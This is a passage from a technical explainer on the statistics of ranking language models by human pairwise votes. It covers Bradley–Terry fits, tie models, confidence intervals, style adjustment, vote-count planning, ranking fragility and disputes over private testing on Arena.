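Real votes arrive in a mixed order, so the effect is much smaller, but it was still large enough to be a problem for Arena. The site's team tried shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results. This steadied the scores but made the confidence intervals too wide, because they included the variation from shuffling. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues announced the move to Bradley–Terry. They explained that Elo is useful when players improve or decline, or when a federation can't recalculate all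 ratings centrally. Arena had the full history of votes, and most of its models did not change.

### Three ways to handle ties

The formulas so far do not account for ties, which are common in Arena votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,374,996 of these votes and found that 20.4% were ties. In 2023, Arena counted a tie as half a win for each model. A's total of 60 wins over B could therefore consist of 50 actual wins and 20 ties without changing the fitted gap between the two models.

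The Rao–Kupper model gives ties their own probability. The rater declares a tie when the two responses seem closer than some threshold:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i + \nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

The tie parameter $\nu$ is at least 1, and at exactly 1 there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The Davidson model instead adds a third term to the denominator:

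$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}$$

Here $\nu$ can be any positive number, and ties disappear as it approaches zero. In both models, ties are most likely between equally strong competitors.

Suppose A has 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses against B. Counting ties as half-wins puts A 70 points ahead, the Rao–Kupper model 74 and the Davidson model 89. All three fit these votes exactly. The gaps differ because each model defines strength differently. In Davidson's model, the ratio of strengths is the odds among decisive votes, here 50 to 30, so ties don't reduce the gap. A developer should therefore never compare scores from different tie models, and the table of points and win rates above doesn't apply directly to Rao–Kupper or Davidson scores.

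Neither model fits Arena's ties well. Ameli and colleagues found errors above 10% in the predicted tie outcomes, because the models use a single $\nu$ for all pairs. How often two equally strong language models tie may also depend on how similar their writing is. When the researchers let $\nu$ vary between pairs, the errors fell by two orders of magnitude. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the version they used for their main ranking has 2,580 tie parameters for 3,455 pairs, but they also report better predictions. The top language models kept stable ranks under all the methods, while lower-ranked ones moved more. Counting ties as half-wins is usually good enough for choosing a winner, but a developer who wants to predict how often users will see no difference needs one of the tie models.

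### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary with a different sample of votes. The computer draws 300 votes at random from the 300 in the example, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the strengths to these votes, repeats the process many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *VisionArena* used 100 repetitions, which is few for estimating the ends of a 95% range.

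The other approach is a formula known as the sandwich, because one matrix sits between two copies of another:

$$\hat V = H^{-1} G H^{-1}, \quad H = \sum_t p_t(1 - p_t)\,x_t x_t^{\top}, \quad G = \sum_t (y_t - p_t)^2\,x_t x_t^{\top}$$

For vote $t$, $x_t$ is the row of 1, −1 and zeros, $y_t$ is the result and $p_t$ is the predicted probability that the first model wins. $H$ measures the variation predicted by the fitted Bradley–Terry model, and $G$ measures the observed errors. When the fit is good, $H$ and $G$ are almost equal and the formula gives approximately $H^{-1}$, the ordinary variance. The sandwich formula remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. It also handles ties, counted as half-wins, correctly. A tie between equal models has no prediction error, but the ordinary formula assigns it the variance of a coin toss, which makes the interval too wide.

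In the example, A leads B by 74 points with a standard error of 29, so the 95% interval for the lead runs from 17 to 131 points. B leads C by 38 points, with an interval from −18 to 95. The votes are enough to rank A above B, but not to settle the order of B and C.

Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich estimator in their 2024 paper because it gave smaller intervals in large samples. According to the changelog, Arena bootstrapped the leaderboard's intervals until July 2025, when it switched to a closed-form calculation that gave very similar results with much less computation.

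At the same time, Arena introduced a scheme that gives less weight to votes on pairs that appear often, so that they don't dominate the fit. This widened the intervals, since a few votes on a rare pair now count heavily. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the weights keep the scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. That can hold only for pairs of models that have been compared, and the weights don't correct for who votes or what they ask.

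Both methods understate uncertainty if they treat related votes as independent. A rater who dislikes long answers will repeatedly vote against a wordy model, and ten such votes contain less information than one vote from each of ten people. If each rater casts ten votes and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of an average is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as large as it would be if the votes were independent. Applying that factor to the variance of A's lead over B raises the standard error from 29 to 40 points. The interval then runs from −5 to 152, so the lead is no longer clear.

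The remedy is to resample whole raters. Each time the bootstrap draws a rater, it includes all of that rater's votes. In the sandwich formula, the developer adds up $(y_t - p_t)\,x_t$ over each rater's votes before multiplying the sum by its transpose. When several people judge the same prompt, as with GDPval's nine comparisons per task, the same methods apply with votes grouped by prompt. If both raters and prompts repeat, a simple check is to calculate the interval once by rater and once by prompt, then report the wider one.

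Arena's early data averaged 2.7 votes per user, and when its video comparisons ran on the chat platform Discord, several people could vote on the same pair of clips. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many votes it keeps on the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. This stops one popular prompt from having too much influence, but the remaining votes on a repeated prompt are still related.

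### Reading ranks from intervals

Fixing C at zero gives C no interval of its own, so for a leaderboard it is better to fix the average. With the average at 1000, the example becomes:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1062 | 1029–1095 | 1 |
| B | 988 | 956–1021 | 2–3 |
| C | 950 | 917–983 | 2–3 |

The last column follows the method that LMArena (now Arena) adopted to replace a single rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. The site also shows a raw rank, which is the order of the scores.

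Previously the leaderboard showed only each model's best possible rank. This favoured models with few votes, because their scores had wide intervals that overlapped with those of more models above them. A new model could share first place mainly because its score was still uncertain.

LMArena calls two models tied if their possible ranks overlap, which is a looser test than whether their score intervals overlap. Say model X has an interval of 1480–1490, Z has 1485–1495 and Y has 1491–1500. Y's interval is entirely above X's, but Z's overlaps both. Y could therefore rank first or second and X second or third, so they count as tied because either could rank second.

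Two models aren't necessarily tied when their confidence intervals overlap, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes Arena as treating them that way. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 5 points, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 19.6 points apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 13.9 points apart. To find out whether one model beats another, a developer should calculate the interval for the difference between their scores.

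Testing every pair this way can produce false winners. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would wrongly declare a winner in about two of them on average. Chiang and colleagues widened their intervals so that all the true scores would fall inside them at once with the stated probability, as a claim about the whole ranking requires. These intervals still reflect only random variation between votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some top places depended on very few votes.

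### Adjusting for style

A Bradley–Terry score includes everything that wins votes, including length and formatting. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that started Arena tried to separate these from the rest by adding them to the regression:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j + \gamma^{\top} z)}}$$

Here $z$ contains the style differences between the two responses, and $\gamma$ contains their fitted weights. LMSYS measured style by length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the sum for the two responses, so a 20-token difference counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then normalised the results to make the weights comparable.

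LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When it left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111 because it then included part of the effect of length. If one unit of the normalised length difference is one standard deviation, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a 43-point lead.

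| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leader stayed first, but two small models fell well below most of the larger ones. Many models shared ranks, so a modest change in score could move a model several places. Grok-2-mini's fall of 12 places may therefore exaggerate the change in votes behind it.

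The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. The regression measures only how length relates to winning, so it can't separate padding that impressed readers from explanation that helped them. If a model always works through its reasoning, its answers will be longer and more often correct. A length difference of one unit on every prompt then lowers its score by 43 points, even if the extra text is what made the answers better. LMSYS gives the same example of reasoning steps and says it hopes to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

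Depending on the feature, an adjustment can remove real differences in quality along with bias. Arena's correction for position removes only bias, because appearing on the left doesn't make a response better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* adjusts for loading time as well as style. Speed is a real benefit to users, but it depends partly on the servers. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the method to emojis and emotional tone, but a positive tone might go along with better answers.

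Style weights from one kind of task may not suit another. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects on its search leaderboard and went back to the plain model there. Publishing both rankings is usually best. If a model leads in only one, readers know that its lead depends on how much style should count.

### Checking the assumptions

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single strength score, but a model's strength may vary over time or across subjects. In 2023, Arena had combined votes on two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Chiang and colleagues could not immediately tell whether users really preferred the older version, because the mix of voters might have changed and the March version had never been compared with the newest models. They brought it back to collect direct comparisons, and it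 still did well in the first 1,000 new votes. A developer can make a similar check by fitting early and late votes separately.

Differences between topics can be much larger. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 53% of the comparisons on film recommendations and 97% on programming games in Python, equivalent to leads of about 23 and 585 points. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge and the samples were small, so the figures are rough. But no single gap describes both topics, and the overall score depends on how often people ask about each. Fitting each category separately shows these differences. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, covers a related case in which several subsystems contribute to a competitor's strength.

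The model also cannot represent cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60 votes out of 100, then A, B and C each have 100 wins from 200 comparisons. The fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the leaderboard shows none of the three clear preferences. Such a cycle could occur if A is more accurate than B, B is clearer than C, and C has a tone that people prefer to A's.

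To detect cycles, a developer compares the observed and predicted win rates for every pair:

$$X^2 = \sum_{i<j} \frac{n_{ij}\,(\text{observed}_{ij} - \text{predicted}_{ij})^2}{\text{predicted}_{ij}\,(1 - \text{predicted}_{ij})}$$

If the statistical model is right and the votes are independent, $X^2$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of pairs compared, minus the number of models compared, plus one. The cycle gives 12 on one degree of freedom, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. The worked example gives 0.03, which shows no sign of a problem.

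The fit can be poor even without a cycle. If A had beaten C 85% of the time, the order would still be clear, but the odds wouldn't multiply. With hundreds of thousands of votes, the test will detect even misfits too small to matter, so the size of the largest differences is more useful than the test alone. When the decision between two models is close, their direct comparisons are worth reporting next to the scores.

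When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, the scores depend on which opponents are in the pool. If every pair has equal weight, Bradley–Terry ranks models by their average win rate against all the others. B beats C, so adding several near-copies of C to the cycle above would put B first even though B hasn't improved.

Finally, the model treats voters as interchangeable. Fitting it separately to different groups of voters can reveal differences in taste, like the age differences in HUMAINE. To find voters who click at random, Chiang and colleagues compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. They tried this on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly. Chiang and colleagues describe this as a true positive rate of about 90%, but by the usual definition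 the rate was 52%, since the test caught 13 of the 25 suspicious users.

Arena began removing users with anomalous voting patterns in September 2025. Such a filter can also exclude careful people with unusual preferences. A developer who uses one should fit the ranking with and without the removed votes, and read some of the removed users' prompts before deciding that those users weren't paying attention.

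## How many votes are needed and how easily a ranking changes

A confidence interval shows what a developer can conclude from a set of votes, but the developer has to pay for the votes before calculating it. To avoid buying too few, the developer can first calculate how many votes are needed to detect a lead of a given size.

Suppose people compare two models $n$ times, the votes are independent, and the developer tests whether the better model's win rate differs from 50%. When the models are close, the win rate has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A test at the 5% significance level requires an observed lead of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. If $\delta$ is the distance between the true win rate and one half, then

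$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} = \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 on the right matches the one in the significance test only by coincidence.

| True win rate | Gap on Arena's scale (points) | Votes needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 35 | 784 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 51.4% | 10 | about 9,500 |
| 50.7% | 5 | about 37,900 |

For small gaps, the number of votes needed is roughly 950,000 divided by the square of the gap in points, so halving the gap quadruples the votes. GDPval estimated that each expert comparison costs $86. At that price, the 9,500 votes needed for a 10-point gap would cost over $800,000.

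A test with too few votes will usually miss the better model, and it will exaggerate any lead it does find. If the better model's true win rate is 55%, a test with 100 votes detects its lead only about 17% of the time. A significant result requires about 60 wins, so whenever the test detects the lead, the observed win rate is about 60% or higher instead of 55%.

### Ties and repeated prompts

Ties reduce the random error in a win rate but also pull it towards 50%. If a share $t$ of the votes are ties and each counts as half a win, the formula becomes $n \approx 1.96(1-t)/\delta^2$. For example, if a model wins 55% of decisive votes and 20% of all votes are ties, about Arena's share, its win rate is 54%. The developer then needs 980 votes, of which 784 will be decisive, the same number of decisive votes as before, because ties don't help to show which model is better. Levtsov and Ustalov likewise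 found that pairwise rankings need more comparisons to settle when ties are frequent.

The calculation changes if the gap comes from scores that already count ties as half-wins. A 10-point gap then still means a win rate of 51.4%, and if 20% of votes are ties, the number of votes needed falls from 9,500 to about 7,600.

The developer also needs more votes when several people judge the same prompt. The design effect is the factor by which the number rises:

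$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of votes per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. If the models are evenly matched and raters agree 70% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.4. Three votes per prompt then give a design effect of 1.8, so detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,410 votes on 470 prompts. If each rater also casts ten related votes, as in the earlier example, the design effect rises to about 2.7 and the number of votes needed rises to about 2,120.

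More raters can't fully make up for too few prompts. If votes on the same task had a correlation of 0.4, GDPval's nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks would be equivalent to only about 470 independent votes, enough to detect a win rate of about 56.5%. Even with unlimited experts, the 220 tasks would be equivalent to no more than 550 independent votes. The true correlation may be lower, because the nine comparisons covered three different responses from each model.

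### Why finalists are hard to separate

Screening removes the pairs that are easiest to tell apart. Suppose the true strengths of ten candidates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 points. Two candidates chosen at random will be about 34 points apart on average, a gap that takes roughly 800 votes to detect. The best two will be about 16 points apart on average, which takes roughly 3,700 votes to detect.

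In the earlier screening example, each pair of finalists received 1,000 votes, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 31 points or more. If the finalists are 16 points apart, the developer should give the remaining pairs some of the votes that screening saved.

The Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of votes needed because votes on A against C and B against C also help compare A with B. When people compare $M$ closely matched models equally often, each pair needs only $2/M$ as many direct votes as it would alone. For a 16-point gap, three finalists need about 7,400 votes in total instead of 11,100. This saving depends on Bradley–Terry fitting the votes, so it can't be relied on if the finalists form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

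### Testing many pairs

The formula assumes that the developer has planned to test only one pair. With more pairs, the developer needs a correction to limit false winners. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With three pairs, the threshold for each test is 1.67%, and each pair needs a third more votes. With the 45 pairs among ten models, the threshold is 0.11%, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 20,300 votes per pair instead of 9,500.

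Holm's method gives the same protection against false winners but is less strict. The developer tests the clearest difference against 5% divided by the number of pairs, the next against 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first difference that fails.

Developers often don't need every comparison. A developer deciding whether to replace the current model with one particular candidate can name that pair in advance and test it without correcting for multiple comparisons. This exemption doesn't apply if the developer chooses the pair after seeing which result looks best.

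### Choosing pairs and deciding when to stop

Collecting the same number of votes on every pair wastes many votes. Ruling out a model 100 points behind the leader takes about 100 votes, while ruling out one 10 points behind takes about 9,500. An adaptive method uses early votes to select which pairs should get more.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reproduces a rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed for Arena. The chance of showing voters pair $a$ next is proportional to

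$$\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_a}{n_a + 1}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair and $\Sigma_a$ is the estimated variance of its result. The formula measures how much one more vote would narrow the interval. With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as one with 400. This works well for making a whole leaderboard more precise. A developer who only wants to find the best model should also drop candidates that are clearly behind and concentrate on the leaders.

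Checking results during collection and stopping as soon as one model is significantly ahead also makes a false winner more likely. If two models are equally good and the developer tests at the 5% level after each tenth of the planned votes, this procedure will declare a false winner about 19% of the time. With 20 checks, the figure is about 25%, and if voting and checking continue without limit, a false winner is eventually certain. The running win rate drifts by chance, and each check is another opportunity to find it far enough from 50% to look significant. Stopping at that point also prevents later votes from correcting it.

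Fixing the number of votes in advance avoids this error. A developer who wants to be able to stop early can use stricter thresholds instead. With five equally spaced checks, Pocock's method requires a lead of 2.41 standard errors at each one. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last check, so early stopping is rare, but the maximum number of votes is only about 3% higher than with a fixed number.

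It is also safe to stop collecting votes when the interval reaches a chosen width, because for close models the width depends almost entirely on the number of votes and not on which model is ahead. Readers of live leaderboards can make the same mistake as someone who stops collecting votes because a model is ahead, if they notice a model only on the day it is first.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, tested how few votes someone would have to remove to change a ranking. In one set of 57,477 votes from Arena, removing two changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both previews of GPT-4.

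The researchers couldn't try every possible combination of votes, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models. In the notation of the sandwich formula, removing vote $t$ reduces model $i$'s lead over model $j$ by approximately

$$(e_i - e_j)^{\top} H^{-1} x_t\,(y_t - p_t)$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 for model $i$ and zeros elsewhere. They removed the votes with the largest effects in the right direction, fitted the ranking again and checked whether the order had changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real. The method can miss some reversals, because several votes may matter together even when none stands out alone.

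They also used ranks based on confidence intervals, in which several models can share first place, and counted how many removals changed that group.

| Data (human votes) | Total votes | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group sharing first place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
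| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one of the GPT-4 previews lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. GPT-5.1 preferred the GPT-4 answer in both cases, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the votes were outliers. But the method tends to select upsets, because a surprising result makes $y_t - p_t$ large. The voters weren't necessarily careless just because their votes look unusual.

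The main result reflects a near-tie between the top two models. In another test, the researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, and the leader stayed first in only 77 of 100 trials. Removing 1% at random normally shifts a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that disappears in 23% of trials must be only about 0.07 standard errors, far below the 1.96 that the usual test requires. A confidence interval for the difference between the two models would have shown that the votes couldn't separate them.

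The percentages can also mislead, because larger datasets tend to look more fragile by this measure even when their conclusions are equally well supported. Even if all 57,477 votes had compared the same two models and the lead had just reached significance, removing about 470 winning votes, or 0.8%, would erase that lead. For MT-Bench's 3,355 votes, the equivalent is about 114, or 3.4%.

Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench's leader may have been harder to displace because the benchmark used 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters. MT-Bench also ranked only six models, and the gap at the top may have been larger. Another of their experiments supports the explanation that a larger gap made the difference. When they took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, the number of votes that had to be removed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. It rose to 63 when they took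 out the second- to fifth-placed models.

The results for shared first places show that rankings can still change easily when they use intervals. Any rule that puts models either inside or outside a group will have cases close to the line, where a few votes decide whether a model is included. On WebDev Arena, removing 160 votes made the only first-place model share its rank.

The method is most useful when a lead is statistically significant but might depend on a few unusual votes. This can happen when only a few comparisons connect two groups of models, or when the ranking gives rare pairs extra weight. The developer can then check the influential responses for errors. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, said in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that a user may have misclicked or not paid attention. Removing a vote just because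 it changes the winner would bias the result, so the developer needs a separate reason to discard it.

### The best of many tries

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score creates the same bias as reusing the screening prompts. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. The average excess is about 3 points for two versions and about 11 for 50.

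Luck accounts for much less of the gain when the versions really differ in strength. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 5, the best of ten scores will be about 32 points above the average. About 30 of those points are real improvement and about 2 are luck.

The remedy is again fresh data, with the chosen version scored on new votes alone. Combining them with the old votes reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the first 2,000 votes make the chosen version look 12 points too good, adding 2,000 new votes will reduce the expected excess to 6 points, and adding a further 18,000 will reduce it to about 1.

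### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined whether some companies gained this kind of advantage on Arena. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete there. They combined several sources covering about 2 million comparisons and 243 models. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. This method is imperfect because models can name the wrong developer.

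*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4. Companies could publish the score of the version they chose to release and leave the others private. The paper called this an unstated policy that favoured certain companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site could handle. It said it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena confirmed that it published results only for publicly available models, which makes this selection possible.

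The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raised scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores, so the size of the gain was not evidence about the real leaderboard. Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrived.

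Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible as the effect of luck alone. A score from 3,000 decisive votes against well-measured opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the top scorer among 50 equally good versions would look about 14 points better than it is. A 100-point gain would require large real differences between versions, and most of the gain from picking the best one would then be real, as Arena argued. But 11 points is still most of the 15-point gap between first and tenth place in early September 2026.

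The researchers also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the 17-point difference is only about 1.1 standard errors. With intervals this wide, two scores for the same model would differ by about 12 points on average. A company could therefore gain places by submitting a model twice and publishing only the better score, even though the test shows no fault in Arena's scoring.

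### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Companies with more models on Arena, or models that appear more often, receive more prompts that they could use for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34% of the comparisons the researchers sampled, while the highest rate for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to improve users' experience. Choosing pairs for that purpose may benefit users, but it differs from choosing them to reduce uncertainty.

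Arena also disputed a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, putting their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as open. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights released. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The researchers tested whether the data helps by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly.

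Going from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that the experiment used an AI judge and a fixed benchmark, so it didn't demonstrate such a gain in live human votes. The researchers noted that ArenaHard's ranking had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a high correlation across models doesn't guarantee that training on Arena's prompts raises both scores equally. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data helps on similar prompts, but weak evidence of how many places a company would gain on the live site.

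Some advantage is likely because prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. If the mix of prompts changes after a model leaves, its old votes no longer reflect how it would perform now. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a change altered the final order. Arena said it would mark retired models clearly and state that every provider may test several versions.

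Arena also promised to label a score "provisional" when a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until the released model received 2,000 new votes. Readers get a warning, but if Arena keeps the earlier votes, the score will still contain part of the selection bias after the label is removed.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Private testing attracted attention partly because of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place on Arena in April 2025, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public release didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled responses that the leaderboard version did.

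In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. The site released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the model's public version. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that this version ranked below rivals that were months old. In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the company had labelled its entry "Experimental" and that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

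Voters may well have preferred the experimental model, but its score didn't apply to the model that people could download. Random error is unlikely to be the main problem here, and more votes would only have made the experimental model's score more precise. By September 2025, LMArena had a policy of listing only generally available models.

### When the votes can't separate the leaders

Suppose a developer collects 5,000 independent votes on two finalists, A and B, and A wins 50.6% of them with no ties. A is about 4 rating points ahead, but the 95% interval runs from about 6 points behind to 14 points ahead. The developer should report that the votes didn't establish a winner, and give the interval, the number of votes, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect, which was about 14 points.

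Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the models are equal. To claim that they are practically equivalent, the developer has to decide before voting how large a gap would matter. If gaps below 15 points are unimportant, the developer can make that claim, because the whole interval falls within that margin. If a 5-point gap would matter, the result is inconclusive.

Collecting more votes may not be worth the cost. If the true gap is 4 points, detecting it would take nearly 60,000 votes. The developer could instead choose the model that is cheaper, faster, or better on separate tests of accuracy and safety. It should then state that reason and list the two models as tied for first in the human ranking.

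## Testing whether the human votes confirm the automatic ranking

Whether the human votes confirm the automatic ranking that produced the shortlist depends on what the developer wants to claim. The claim may be that raters prefer the top-ranked model, that they would put the whole shortlist in the same order, or that the reward model or AI judge behind the ranking is reliable enough to use on other models.

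### Choosing the claim before collecting votes

To confirm the winner, the developer needs votes between the automatic winner and each other finalist, and the interval for the winner's lead must lie above zero in every comparison. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. If one rival is as good as the automatic winner, a false confirmation can happen only if the test against that rival wrongly shows a lead, and requiring the other tests to succeed as well can only make this rarer. However, requiring every test to succeed also raises the chance of missing a true winner. With two rivals and an 80% chance of success in each test, both tests succeed only about 64% of the time. About a third more votes would raise the chance to 90% for each test and 81% for both.

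Confirming the order takes many more votes, because they must separate every neighbouring pair. If five finalists are evenly spread over 15 points, neighbours are less than 4 points apart, and each neighbouring pair needs nearly 70,000 votes, which few developers will think worth collecting.

To confirm the evaluator's ranking, the developer also needs human votes on some low-ranked models, because votes on the finalists alone can't show whether the evaluator rejected a better model.

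Before voting starts, the developer should write down the claim being tested, the smallest gap that matters, the number of votes to collect and how ties will be treated. Otherwise it is easy to find some kind of agreement afterwards. An automatic ranking that ordered three finalists at random would still match the raters' winner a third of the time, and their order on at least two of the three pairs half the time.

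### Two ways to compare rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If $C$ pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, $D$ pairs are in opposite orders and there are no ties, then for $n$ models

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between model $i$'s two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Both are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Take five models and two possible results of a human evaluation:

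| Model | Automatic rank | Human rank, result 1 | Human rank, result 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In result 1, raters reversed two of the ten pairs, A–B and A–C, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. The squared rank differences are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. Result 2 also has two reversed pairs and the same squared differences in another order, so both coefficients are the same. But raters put the automatic winner first in result 2 and third in result 1. Neither coefficient gives extra weight to first place, so a developer who cares about the winner has to check directly whether raters also ranked it first.

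Five models are also too few for a correlation of this size to mean much. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a tau of at least 0.6, so a random order would reach that threshold about 12% of the time. With three finalists, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

### A correlation near 1 with a random top five

If an automatic ranking of 40 models puts the bottom 35 in the right order and the top five in random order, Spearman's correlation will average about 0.998 and Kendall's tau about 0.987. If it reverses the top five, the figures are still 0.996 and 0.974. AutoEval's reported correlation above 0.98 would therefore be possible even with the top five reversed.

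Gao and colleagues tested how well automatic rankings agree with human votes when the models are close. They compared Arena's ratings of 18 models with rankings based on 12 AI judges and two sets of prompts, Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard. One of the best combinations used GPT-4o to grade single responses to the Arena Hard prompts and averaged the grades. Its Spearman correlation with Arena was 0.963 and its tau was 0.869. For 18 models without ties, that tau means that 10 of the 153 pairs were in the wrong order, the same number as if only the top five models were reversed.

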